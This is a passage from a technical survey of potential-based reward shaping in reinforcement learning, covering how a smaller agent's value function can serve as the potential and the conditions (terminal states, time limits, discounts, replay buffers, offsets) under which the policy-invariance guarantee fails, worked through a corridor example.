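which is zero only if Φ(s) is zero. In the corridor with the random agent's values, the step from S to M pays 0.06 and the step back costs 0.19, so the round trip loses 0.11 after discounting. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, makes the more careful claim that no cycle gives a net benefit. That is right for positive potentials, but if Φ(s) is negative the formula gives a positive number. At a potential of −5 and a discount of 0.9, a loop of two steps earns 0.95.

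Negative potentials arise in ordinary tasks. If a task penalizes each step and gives no positive reward, every non-terminal state has a negative value, and a small agent trained on the task will normally have learned negative estimates. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows that such potentials can reward a step in the wrong direction. With a discount factor of 0.9, moving from a state at −5 to a slightly worse one at −5.2 gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−5.2) + 5 = 0.32, and any drop from −5 smaller than about 0.56 also gives a positive reward.

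None of this contradicts the theorem. As Bahrpeyma explains, individual steps around a cycle may have positive shaping rewards, but the discounted total is the same for every policy. From the state at −5, that total is 5. An agent that goes round the loop first collects 0.95 of this, then is back where it started two steps later, where the remaining shaping rewards are worth 0.81 × 5 = 4.05. The loop changes the timing of the shaping rewards but not their discounted total, and the agent also incurs the task's own penalty for two wasted steps.

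## Conditions under which the guarantee fails

Potential-based shaping keeps the optimal policies because the reward it adds when the agent enters a state is subtracted when the agent leaves. This cancellation fails if the agent never leaves the state, if the added reward has the wrong discount, or if the potential changes between the addition and the subtraction. The agent then keeps part of the added reward, which acts much like a direct bonus. A potential from a trained network can have all of these problems, though most are simple to fix.

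### Terminal states

When an episode ends, there is no next step on which to charge the agent for its last state. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, works out what is left over. For an episode that ends in state s_N after N steps,

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent can't influence Φ(s₀), but its actions determine where the episode ends, so the term γᴺΦ(s_N) can change which policy is best. Setting the potential of every terminal state to zero removes the term. This condition is now a standard part of the theorem, but Grześ points out that Ng, Harada and Russell considered only the shaping rewards in goal states, not the potential of those states.

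A value network can easily violate the condition. Training code normally hard-codes the value of a terminal state as zero, so the network never has to learn it. The network's output for a terminal state therefore depends on how it generalises from other states, and a finished task often looks much like an almost finished one, which has a high value.

Suppose that the three-state corridor has an extra exit X, which the agent can reach from S in one step. It pays 0 and ends the episode. The potential is accurate for the other three states, but the network outputs 2 for X. Leaving through the exit then earns

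0 + 0.9 × 2 − 0.9 = 0.9

while walking to the goal earns a shaped reward of 0 on both steps. The best policy is to leave at once, which earns nothing on the real task. With Φ(X) = 0, leaving earns −0.9 and the goal still earns 0, so the goal is better by 0.9, exactly as in the original task. A smaller mixing weight would also have avoided the failure, since leaving is better only when w is above 0.5, but nobody would know that limit in advance.

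Grześ's example has two terminal states. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. The agent prefers the one with no reward whenever the discount factor is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

Grześ had earlier proposed setting the final step's shaping reward to zero and leaving the potential unchanged. The 2017 paper rejects this because the same error can then occur one step earlier. In the corridor with the misordered estimate and w = 2, the step from S to M has a shaping reward of 2 × (0.9 × 0.2 − 0.9) = −1.44. If the last step has no shaping reward, the reward at the goal adds only 0.9 when discounted to S, for a total of −0.54. The agent therefore leaves through the exit, which gives 0.

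Giving all terminal states the same potential is not enough either. If X and G both had a potential above 10, the agent would prefer the exit, because it would collect the leftover potential one step sooner. If both were below −1.11, the agent would do best never to finish.

The repair is to set the potential to zero in terminal states, which takes one line of code. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) does this. It trains a network to score camera images of a robot's progress and uses the scores as the potential in all other states.

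### Time limits

Many training programs cut an episode off after a fixed number of steps. Grześ counts the state where this happens as terminal for that episode, even if it is an ordinary state in the middle of the task. An agent that is at M when time runs out therefore keeps the last reward it received for being there.

In the corridor with the accurate estimate and a limit of ten steps, this payment is worth 0.9¹⁰w ≈ 0.35w from the start. Reaching the goal is worth 0.9, so if w exceeds 2.58, waiting at M until the time limit is better than finishing. With a limit of 100 steps, the threshold for w rises to more than 33,000. Discounting makes the payment small only if the limit is long compared with the agent's horizon. At a discount of 0.999, the payment keeps about 90 percent of its value over 100 steps, and the threshold falls to 1.1.

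Grześ's fix is to set the potential to zero at the state where an episode is cut off. That state can keep its usual potential in other episodes where the agent passes through it.

However, setting the potential to zero at the time limit is wrong for a learner that treats the limit as an interruption instead of an ending. Such a learner estimates later rewards by adding the critic's discounted value for the last state. Under shaping, the critic's values are the original ones minus the potential, so this estimate already subtracts γΦ(s_N). The last shaping reward normally adds γΦ(s_N) back. Setting the potential to zero would remove that term and make the estimated return too low by γΦ(s_N). The potential should therefore be zero exactly where the learner treats future reward as zero.

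This choice can affect every episode. In Müller and Kudenko's robot tasks, every episode runs to its step limit, which is 500 in one set of tasks and 280 in the other, because the robot earns a reward for each step the object stays in its goal position.

### The wrong discount

It is tempting to define the shaping reward as the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which looks like a natural measure of progress. If the large agent discounts its rewards, this is a mistake. The plain difference equals

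[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is ordinary potential-based shaping, which changes every policy's return by the same constant. The rest is a direct bonus weighted by 1 − γ.

In the corridor that weight is 0.1, the threshold at which staying at M becomes as good as finishing. With the accurate estimate, moving from M to the goal earns 1 − 1 = 0, and staying earns 1 − 1 = 0 on every step, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. If the potential is twice as large, finishing earns 1 − 2 = −1 and staying still earns 0, so the agent never finishes.

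In the corridor, the mistake matters just as much when γ is close to 1. The weight of the unwanted bonus and the threshold are both 1 − γ, so they shrink at the same rate. At a discount of 0.999, both are only 0.001, and the agent is still indifferent between staying and finishing.

More generally, if the shaping reward uses a discount of γ′ while the large agent learns with γ, the difference acts as a direct bonus with weight γ′ − γ. When γ′ is the smaller of the two, the weight is negative, so the agent loses a little reward for entering states with high potential. This does no harm in the corridor, but it can if the potentials are negative. Take a task where every step costs 1 and the discount is 0.9. A small agent that never found the goal would value every state at −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. Suppose that the large agent is one step from the goal and the shaping reward uses 0.8 by mistake. Staying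 put earns

−1 + 0.8 × (−10) + 10 = 1

on every step, or 10 in total, while finishing earns −1 + 10 = 9. With the correct discount, staying would earn 0 in total and finishing would still earn 9.

The shaping term must use the large agent's discount factor. The small agent may have trained with a different one, which affects how useful its values are but does not break the guarantee, since any bounded function can serve as a potential.

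### Potentials that change during training

Everything so far assumed that the borrowed value is frozen. If the small agent is still learning, a state's potential can change between the moment the large agent enters it and the moment it leaves. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, identify the assumption of a fixed potential as a limitation of the earlier proofs. Their theorem allows the potential to change at every step, provided that the shaping reward has the form

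F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

where Φₜ is the potential at the time the agent arrived in s, and Φₜ₊₁ is the potential at the time it arrives in s′. The indices make the cancellation work. On the next step, the agent pays Φₜ₊₁(s′) for leaving s′, which is the same number it received for entering, whatever has happened to the potential since. The discounted total is −Φ₀(s₀), under the same conditions on boundedness and terminal states as before.

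For example, the small agent might value M at 0.2, as in the misordered estimate, and correct this to 1 just after the large agent arrives there. The large agent received 0.9 × 0.2 for arriving, so 0.2 should be subtracted from its reward when it leaves. A program that looks up the new value will subtract 1 instead, and the agent loses an extra 0.8 for acting correctly. The easy way to avoid this is to evaluate each state once, on arrival, and keep the value for the next step.

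Bahrpeyma warns that the theorem covers less than people often assume. Whether it applies depends on what makes the potential change. If the small agent goes on training in its own copy of the environment, the large agent can't affect the potential, and it is enough to treat the small agent's progress as part of the state. If the small agent learns from the large agent's experience, the potential depends on the large agent's past behaviour. Bahrpeyma argues that any guarantee then applies to a much larger process that includes the contents of the learner, and that this doesn't imply the same guarantee for the original task.

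### Replay buffers

Many algorithms store each step in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly, often long after it happened. The potential may have changed since a stored shaping reward was calculated. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways to update the reward. Mismatched recomputation updates the term for the state the agent entered but keeps the old term for the state it left. Consistent relabelling recalculates both terms with the current potential.

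The table shows the difference for steps that the large agent took when the small agent valued M at 0.2. The small agent has since corrected that value to 1.

| Treatment of the old steps | Reward for staying at M | Total for staying forever | Reward for moving to G | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave both terms as they were | −0.02 | −0.2 | 0.8 | Finish |
| Update only the arrival term | 0.7 | 7 | 0.8 | Stay |
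| Update both terms | −0.1 | −1 | 0 | Finish |

Updating only the arrival term produces a reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.7 for standing still, which is far worse than any direct bonus considered so far. Updating both terms gives ordinary potential-based shaping with the current potential. The optimal policies are then correct at every moment, but the critic's values must change whenever the potential does. Bahrpeyma describes this as a sequence of fixed shaping problems, which differs from the single changing process in Devlin and Kudenko's theorem.

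Leaving the old rewards alone looks safe in the table only because all the steps there come from the same period. A real buffer mixes periods. If its steps from S to M date from after the correction and its steps out of M date from before, moving from S to M earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, and going back earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.61. An agent that goes back and forth forever has a shaped return of 2.9 from S, while going to the goal is worth only 0.72. Each reward correctly records what the agent received at the time, but with these rewards combined, the agent does best by never finishing the task. This mixture is extreme, and an ordinary buffer would hold steps of every kind from both periods, which would weaken the effect.

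Bahrpeyma concludes that no storage method preserves the cancellation, keeps an accurate record of past rewards and gives the critic a stable target all at once. One compromise is to change the potential only at set intervals and empty the buffer each time, which wastes data. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study that compares these options. Algorithms that train only on fresh data avoid the buffer problem, though their critics must still adjust whenever the potential changes.

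Müller and Kudenko keep training their system's potential on image comparisons from a small vision-language model, and the system recomputes the shaping rewards in the buffer after each update. They cite Devlin and Kudenko's theorem on changing potentials to argue that the optimal policies stay the same. Bahrpeyma declines to confirm this because it is unclear from the published description whether both terms of the shaping reward are recalculated, and even if they are, that theorem doesn't apply. The most natural reading of the algorithm is that it recalculates both terms with the same updated potential, which would preserve the optimal policies for each version of the task taken separately.

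Their results fit that reading. In a door-opening task with 20 runs per setting, they replaced the vision-language model with a labeller of known accuracy. Even when every label was wrong, the agents eventually learned to do well on the original reward. This result is reassuring for one system on one task, but it can't show that the optimal policies are the same in general.

These problems don't arise if the small agent is frozen. Each state then always has the same potential, so stored rewards don't go out of date and the shaping doesn't make the critic's target drift. But the whole calculation of the potential must be frozen, not just the network's weights. Many agents rescale their inputs using running averages of past observations, and if those averages keep updating, the potential will drift too. Freezing also means that the small agent's mistakes stay in the potential for as long as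 the shaping lasts.

### What the small agent sees and remembers

The theorem assumes that the potential is a function of the state. A small agent's value function satisfies this assumption even if the agent observes less than the large one. For instance, a value computed from a low-resolution image is still a function of the full state, although a coarser one.

The small agent may have more information than the large one. For example, it may have trained in a simulator with access to exact object positions, while the large agent has only a camera. The shaping rewards still cancel along every episode, leaving a total that depends only on the starting situation. The large agent can't influence that situation, so the ranking of the policies it can carry out stays the same. But the shaping reward looks noisy to the large agent, because two situations that look identical on camera can have different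 potentials. A critic that has to give both the same value can't subtract the right potential from each. If the critic also bootstraps, the errors can spread to other states, and the theorem doesn't guarantee which policy the agent will end up with.

Another risk arises if the large agent receives its past rewards as an input, as some agents with memory do. The shaping rewards then reveal information about the hidden positions, and the agent may learn to rely on this information, which it will lose when the shaping rewards are removed after training.

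A small agent with memory raises a similar issue, since its value for a state depends on how the agent got there. Bahrpeyma treats such a potential as a fixed function of a larger state that includes the memory, and the guarantee holds for that larger state. In practice, the small network has to process each of the large agent's episodes in full and in order, starting from the same blank memory each time. A replay buffer has to store the resulting values with each step, because the program can't reconstruct them from the state alone.

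### Potentials that depend on the action

Some small agents have no state values to lend. Q-learning, for example, produces an action value Q(s, a) for each action. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe an extension by Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan from 2003 that accepts such a function as a potential:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the action that the agent takes next. The sum still telescopes, but it leaves −Φ(s, a) instead of −Φ(s), and this remainder differs between the actions available in a state. An agent that simply picks the action with the highest shaped value can therefore go wrong.

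The problem occurs even when the small agent is perfect. In the corridor, the optimal action values at S are 0.9 for moving to M and 0.81 for staying. If these serve as the potential and the large agent behaves optimally, the shaped values are 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 and 0.81 − 0.81 = 0, so the two actions look equally good. At w = 2 they become −0.9 and −0.81, so staying looks better. The large agent can correct this by adding the potential back when it chooses an action, which restores the original 0.9 and 0.81.

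Using the small agent's largest action value in each state as the potential is simpler than using an action-dependent potential. This value depends only on the state, so the basic theorem applies.

### The attempt to turn any reward into a potential

Action-dependent potentials are also awkward for giving advice. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe an expert who wants to encourage one action in one state, and so gives that state-action pair a potential of 1 and every other pair 0. Without discounting, an agent that follows the advice receives a shaping reward of 0 − 1 = −1, which discourages the action the expert meant to encourage.

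They proposed a way round this that would let an expert write down any reward, however unsafe, and convert it automatically into a safe one. If it worked, it would rescue the direct bonus. Call the expert's reward R†. While the agent learns the task, it also learns a second action-value function Φ, for the reward −R†. Once Φ is accurate, it satisfies

Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′, a′)]

Rearranging this gives γE[Φ(s′, a′)] − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a), so a shaping reward with potential Φ equals R† on average. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that only the initial potential, Φ₀(s, a), remains after telescoping. If Φ starts at zero, that term is zero, and the agent can choose its actions as usual.

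The converted bonus looked effective in the first experiments. On the 20 by 20 grid where the plain bonus had trapped the agent in a cycle, the agent learned significantly faster with the converted bonus than with no advice. In the pole-balancing task, the agent balanced the pole reliably after about 30 episodes and did better than agents that used advice in three other ways.

If the shaping reward equals R† on average, the agent is in effect training on r + R†, the unsafe reward that the method was supposed to replace. So for an agent that chooses its actions in the ordinary way, the shaping reward can't both equal R† on average and be safe.

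*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) identifies the error in the proof. The remainder equals the initial potential only for the first state and action the agent ever visits. At any later time t, it equals the current potential Φₜ(s, a), which is no longer zero.

In the corridor, let R† be the direct bonus with the accurate estimate and w = 0.2, and suppose the agent stays at M. It collects a bonus of 0.2 on every step, so Φ for staying settles at −0.2/(1 − 0.9) = −2. The real value of staying is 0, so its shaped value is 0 − (−2) = 2. Moving to the goal earns no bonus, so its potential is 0 and its shaped value is 1. These values are the same as under the direct bonus, so the agent stays at M and never finishes. Adding the current potential back restores the correct values of 0 for staying and 1 for finishing.

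Behboudian and colleagues tested this on a 2 by 2 grid with an expert who rewarded moves away from the goal. Over 50 runs, the original method failed to converge to the optimal policy, and more exploration didn't help. The corrected version, which adds Φₜ back, found the optimal policy. But when they switched to an expert who rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one with no advice. They attribute this to Φ becoming more negative as the agent learns about the advice. The correction uses the latest value of Φ, but the agent has already learned from rewards based on earlier, less negative values, so the correction outweighs the encouragement and pushes the agent away from the recommended actions.

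Their alternative is the method mentioned earlier alongside the direct bonus, which keeps the advice in a separate value function and gradually reduces its weight to zero. It recovered from bad advice and learned faster with good advice, both on the small grid and in the two original tasks. These results somewhat overstate its advantage, because they tuned how quickly the weight fell to suit each kind of advice, and someone who borrows a value function usually doesn't know which kind they have. On the small grid, the best setting removed the bad expert's influence after about 5 episodes and the good expert's after about 50.

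## What shaping changes for the learner

Potential-based shaping does not change which policies are optimal, so the smaller agent's value function can affect only how the larger agent learns. It can help the larger agent identify good actions sooner, change which actions it tries first, or reduce the noise in its updates. Which of these happens depends on the learning algorithm.

### A head start for Q-learning

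The simplest version of Q-learning keeps a table with one entry for each state and action. After each step it moves the entry Q(s, a) a little way in the direction of the error

r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

In a note first published in 2003, Wiewiora compares two learners of this kind. One starts from a table Q₀ and receives shaping rewards. The other starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives only the task reward. If both learners train on the same steps, they make exactly the same updates.

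The proof is by induction. At the start, every entry in the second table equals the matching entry in the first table plus Φ(s). Suppose this is still true after some number of steps. The second learner's next error is then

r + γ max over a′ of {Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)} − Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

where Q is the first learner's table. Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, so it can move outside the maximum:

r + [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

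This equals the first learner's error, which includes its shaping reward. Both tables therefore change by the same amount, so the gap between them is still Φ(s), and the same argument applies to the next step.

In the three-state corridor with the accurate estimate, a shaped learner whose table starts at zero gets a shaping reward of −0.09 for staying at S, so its error is also −0.09. The unshaped learner's value at S is 0.9, and its target for staying is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives the same error.

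Shaping gives a tabular learner a head start. With the optimal value function as the potential, the second learner's entries for the best actions are correct from the beginning, and it only has to lower the others. This avoids the slow backward spread of reward information. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) also identifies credit assignment as the main benefit of this kind of shaping. For tasks with a discrete set of states, Wiewiora recommends initializing the table with the potential instead of using shaping rewards. The result also holds for Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that learns from the action the agent takes next.

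The two learners behave identically only if they choose actions based solely on the differences between values, as greedy, ε-greedy and softmax rules do. With values of 1 and 2, a rule that chose actions in proportion to their values would pick the better action 67 percent of the time. Adding a potential of 10 to both values would reduce that to 52 percent.

The potential must also stay fixed. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, instead use a potential that changes during training, the agent's current value estimate multiplied by a constant factor, and show that no fixed potential has the same effect. Their convergence proof applies to tabular learning and requires a positive factor to be below (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is 0.053 at a discount γ of 0.9. They tried factors from 0.5 to 10 on 40 Atari games, and the best overall was about 2, far outside the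 proven range for any usual discount. They report faster training but picked the best factor separately for each game, so using one factor for every game should give a smaller speedup.

Neural networks are a harder case because their outputs can't be set state by state, and each update for one state also changes the values of others. Even if the large agent's network were first trained to reproduce the borrowed value, there is no general theorem showing that it would then learn as a shaped network does. Adding the frozen Φ(s) to the output of an otherwise unchanged network, however, is an exact counterpart. The algebra above still holds because a fixed addition doesn't affect how the output responds to the network's weights. A deep Q-learning agent with shaping is in effect learning a correction to the borrowed value.

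### What remains in a policy gradient

A policy gradient method without a critic weights each action by the return that followed it. From step t onwards, the shaping rewards telescope to −Φ(sₜ). The agent was already in sₜ when it chose its action, so the choice can't affect this sum. The smaller agent's value therefore acts as a baseline, which doesn't change the average update. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) proves this for any potential, and *Beyond Imitation* (2025) contains an undiscounted version for language models.

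This means that shaping doesn't solve the problem of sparse rewards. Suppose that an agent in the long chain of states described earlier has never reached the reward. Its original return is zero in every episode, so its shaped return from sₜ is −Φ(sₜ) whether it went left or right. The negative return makes the chosen action less likely in either case, and over many episodes these changes cancel out, so the agent doesn't learn which way to go, even if Φ is the optimal value function.

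The baseline can still change how noisy the updates are. Early in training, the optimal value may be a poor baseline because it can be far above the current policy's typical return. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues use a one-step task to show that a positive potential makes the updates noisier if it is more than twice the reward of every action. They identify the optimal value function as a likely cause of this problem when the policy is still poor.

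For example, in a corridor that extends forever in the direction away from the goal, with a discount of 0.9, an agent five steps from the goal that moves left or right at random gets an average return of 0.11. The optimal value there is 0.66. Compared with using no baseline, a baseline of 0.66 makes the variance of the policy update from one visit to that state about eight times as large, while a baseline of 0.11 reduces it by more than a quarter. A weak agent's value function may therefore be a better baseline than a perfect one, because it is closer to what the learner can currently achieve.

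### A different target for the critic

Most policy gradient methods in use also train a critic. Let C be a critic that learns from the shaped rewards. Its error after a step is

δ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γC(s′) − C(s)

and regrouping the terms gives

δ = r + γ[C(s′) + Φ(s′)] − [C(s) + Φ(s)]

A shaped agent with critic C has the same error as an unshaped agent with critic C + Φ. The shaped agent's critic therefore has to learn V − Φ instead of V, as Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) point out in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. Once it has, C + Φ equals V and the borrowed value no longer affects the error.

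So the borrowed value matters only while the critic is still inaccurate, and how much it matters depends on how heavily the policy's updates rely on the critic. Schulman and colleagues' method controls this with a setting between 0 and 1. At 1, each update uses the whole observed return, and the borrowed value is only a baseline. At 0, the update uses the next reward plus the critic's estimate for the next state, so the average update is reliable only if C + Φ is accurate for the current policy. Settings in between accept some of this bias in exchange for less noise.

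The low settings are attractive when the critic is untrained and its outputs are near zero. In the corridor with the accurate estimate, the first one-step errors are 0 for moving from S to M and −0.09 for staying, so the agent learns which is better before it has reached the goal. With the misordered estimate, moving gives −0.72 and staying gives −0.09, so the early updates push the agent towards staying at S, where it collects no experience that would correct the value of M. Both the guidance and the risk come from bootstrapping, since neither estimate would bias the average update with full returns.

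The borrowed value can also make what the critic has to learn easier or harder. For the evenly random agent, the true values are 0.6 at S and 0.73 at M, a difference of 0.13. With the accurate estimate as the potential, the critic has to learn −0.3 and −0.27, which differ by only 0.03. With the misordered estimate, it has to learn −0.3 and 0.53, which differ by 0.83, about six times the difference without shaping.

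*When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) tests shaping in something close to the ideal case, a simulated trading game whose known mathematical solution supplies the optimal value function as the potential. The learner uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method. The experiment had five pairs of training runs. Both runs in a pair had the same initial weights and market movements, but only one used shaping. Shaping raised the mean payoff by 1.57, with a 95 percent interval from −5.00 to 8.14, and did better in three of the five pairs. It also raised the standard deviation of the reward per step by about 75 percent. Five pairs are too few to rule out a useful gain, but the result is roughly what the theory predicts for a method whose critic soon learns to cancel the potential. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023) notes that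 shaping doesn't change policy gradients in theory, but that in practice the network and the exploration rule affect what an agent learns in a reasonable time.

### Using an earlier value function as the baseline

If a borrowed value mostly ends up as a baseline, it may be simpler to put it there directly. Rahman and Xue (2023), in *Accelerating Policy Gradient by Estimating Value Function from Prior Computation*, tried this with the baseline

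b(s) = (1 − w)V(s) + wU(s)

where V is the new agent's critic and U comes from an earlier agent. The earlier agents were either deep Q-networks (DQN), which do Q-learning with a neural network, or policy gradient agents with a critic. The new agents used PPO or a variant of it for continuous actions.

| Source of the earlier values | New task | Result with the earlier values |
|---|---|---|
| DQN trained on the same game | Lunar Lander | Reached the score of 200 that counts as solving the task; PPO from scratch had not done so after 8 million steps |
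| DQN trained on the same game | BeamRider (Atari) | About 4,500 points, against just over 2,000 from scratch |
| DQN trained on the same game | Breakout (Atari) | Better than from scratch after about 5 million steps |
| DQN trained on Lunar Lander without wind | Lunar Lander with wind | Clearly higher average score |
| Critic of a simulated walker trained to stand | Running with the same walker | Small but consistent gain |
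| Critic of a simulated walker trained to stand | Standing, in a new run | Score above 800 after 2 million steps; at least 8 million from scratch |

When the game was the same and the source was a DQN, w stayed at 0.9 throughout. Otherwise it started at 0.5 and fell by 0.1 every million steps. The gain in running lasted after w reached zero, so the earlier shaping did more than raise the scores temporarily.

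These results are encouraging, but Rahman and Xue always used the value function from the best of several source runs, and their comparison leaves out the training those runs required. In the three same-game tests, the source DQN also outperformed both PPO agents over 10 million steps, although it took almost ten times as long to run. Each result is based on four to ten runs, and the source agents weren't chosen for being smaller. Rahman and Xue argue that the method leaves the average policy update unchanged. This is true for full returns, but PPO normally bootstraps, and if the mixture also enters the bootstrapped estimate, an inaccurate U can bias the updates. Rahman and Xue themselves warn that a poor estimate could make learning worse.

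### Why a constant matters

Add the same number c to the potential of every non-terminal state. The potential still ranks the states as before, and the optimal policies don't change. But the shaping reward for every ordinary step changes by

γc − c = −(1 − γ)c

and the reward for a step into a terminal state, where the potential must stay at zero, changes by −c. By Wiewiora's equivalence, this is the same as adding c to every initial value in the table.

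Initial values have a large effect on exploration. Wiewiora cites earlier work on tasks where the agent has to reach a goal. The agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal if the initial values are below the optimal ones, but only polynomial time if they are above and actions have predictable results. When the initial values are too high, whatever the agent tries turns out worse than its estimate, so it moves on to something it hasn't tried yet. When they are too low, it may keep repeating the first action that gives an acceptable result.

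Müller and Kudenko show that if every entry in the table starts at Q₀, trying an action for the first time raises its value only if the shaped reward is above (1 − γ)Q₀. A greedy agent repeats the action if its value rises and tries another otherwise. Ideally, the shaped reward is above this threshold for steps in the right direction and below it for all others.

The table shows the total rewards in the corridor with the accurate estimate and with each of four offsets. With initial values of zero, the threshold is also zero.

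| Step | c = −1 | c = −0.1 | c = 0 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S to M | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Stay at S | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.09 | −0.19 |
| M to G | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | −1 |
| Stay at M | 0 | −0.09 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| M back to S | −0.09 | −0.18 | −0.19 | −0.29 |

Any offset between −0.9 and 0, such as −0.1, gives every reward the right sign. With no offset, a correct step's value stays at zero, the same as that of actions the agent hasn't tried. At c = −1, staying at S earns a small positive reward, so an agent that happens to try it first will repeat it and reach M only through a random action. At c = 1, every action looks bad. Finishing looks worst, at −1, and the agent has to stay at M many times before it learns that staying forever has a value of −2.

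The evenly random agent's exact values need no offset here because they already give positive rewards for the two steps towards the goal and negative rewards for the others. A policy's advantages average to zero in each state, so the exact values of any policy give at least one of its actions a positive expected reward, unless all the actions it uses are equally good.

Müller and Kudenko tested the choice of offset on a grid where the agent had to cross from one corner to the opposite one. The potential rose towards the goal, so it ranked the states correctly whatever the offset. They combined initial values of −1, 0 and 1 with different offsets and ran each combination five times for 250,000 steps. When the only reward was at the goal, the agents learned the optimal policy in that time only if the offset matched the initial values. With a mismatched offset, performance didn't improve at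 all during the run.

They repeated the test with a reward of −1 for every step. Again only the matching offset produced optimal behaviour, but some runs learned very quickly and others got stuck. With their discount of 0.95 and initial values of zero, the offset needed to cancel the penalty is −20. This adds 1 to the reward for an ordinary step and 20 to the reward for the last step of an episode, even when the episode times out. Some agents kept returning to a state where an earlier episode had timed out.

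Müller and Kudenko tested DQN on two tasks, running each setting ten times. In Mountain Car, a car must build up speed to climb out of a valley, and each step gives a reward of -1. The potential was the car's speed. Only agents whose offset added 0 or 1 to each step's reward reliably learned the task, and 1 worked best, as the theory predicts. In the second task, balancing a pole on a cart, each step gives a reward of 1. Offsets that lowered the reward or left it unchanged gave faster learning than no shaping, while those that raised it led to almost complete failure. Müller and Kudenko didn't try to match the networks' initial values exactly, because the values of unvisited states drift during training. The DQN results therefore support the direction and rough size of the correction more than the exact formula.

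The small agent's values can easily include an unwanted offset. If it trained with a penalty of 1 per step and a discount of 0.9, its values for states far from the goal are almost 10 lower than they would be without the penalty. If the large agent's task has no such penalty, shaping with those values adds almost 1 to the reward for ordinary steps in that region, so wandering there will look good at first.

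### What theory says about learning time

The results so far describe how shaping changes the updates but not how many steps it saves. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, prove a bound on learning time, although for an algorithm that uses the value estimate differently. They assume a task with a finite number of states and actions, episodes of H steps, and known rewards between 0 and 1. They also assume that the estimate U satisfies

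V⋆(s) ≤ βU(s)

in every state, for some number β of at least 1.

The algorithm counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state and adds a bonus for rarely tried actions. The bonus is roughly proportional to the estimated value of the states an action leads to, so the agent explores less where that estimate is low. The algorithm also caps its own value estimate for each state at βU(s). If an action looks worse than the best alternative even when the next state has its maximum allowed value, the agent drops that action after a limited number of tries. It also stops visiting states it can reach only through such actions. In a maze where the agent starts in the middle and the goal is on the left, a good estimate lets the agent ignore the right half.

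The theorem bounds the regret, the total reward the agent loses over T episodes compared with an optimal policy. In the usual bound, the main term grows with H² and √(SAT), where S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. In the new bound, S counts only the states that the estimate can't rule out, and H² becomes H times the largest value of βU. A second term, for ruling out the other states, grows only with the logarithm of T.

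A lower upper bound doesn't prove that the agent learns faster in a particular task, and because this algorithm doesn't use potential-based shaping, the theorem doesn't carry over to that method. The condition on U is also hard to meet with a value function borrowed from another agent. If the small agent never found the reward and values every state at zero, no β satisfies the condition. Underestimating even one state can also make the cap too loose at another. In the corridor, the misordered estimate gives 0.2 for M where the optimal value is 1, so β must be at least 5. The cap at S is then at least 4.5, much too high to rule out staying there, while the accurate estimate with β = 1 would rule it out.

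In simulated mazes, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues found that their algorithm had lower regret than the same method without a value estimate, and that the cap usually helped more than the scaled bonus. The gain was large in a corridor with a long dead end behind the starting point and much smaller in a corridor that led only to the goal. Raising β from 1.2 to 1.5 made little difference, but very large values slowed learning, especially where few routes led to the goal. The researchers made each estimate by multiplying the optimal values by independent random factors, so the errors were scattered evenly over the maze. A weaker agent's errors are more likely to cluster in states it rarely visited.

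## What a smaller agent's estimate gets wrong, and what transfer experiments show

A weaker agent's errors don't average out across the states of a task, because they depend on how well the agent plays, which states it has visited and what it can observe.

### Undervalued, overvalued and merged states

A value function can be exactly right for the small agent and still too low for the large one. Suppose the three-state corridor has a ledge one step from S. Crossing it takes three correct moves in a row, each a choice between two actions. A wrong move ends the episode with no reward, and the third correct move ends it with a reward of 5. For an agent that knows the moves, the ledge is worth 0.9² × 5 = 4.05. An agent that chooses actions uniformly at random gets across one time in eight, so for that agent the ledge is worth only 0.51, compared with 0.52 for S and 0.70 for M.

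If these values are used as the potential, the shaping reward is −0.06 for stepping onto the ledge and 0.11 for moving to M. A learner that maximises only its next reward therefore goes to M and then to G, for a return of 0.9 instead of 3.65. But the error affects only that decision. On the ledge, the values give a shaping reward of 0.51 for the first correct move and −0.51 for a wrong one.

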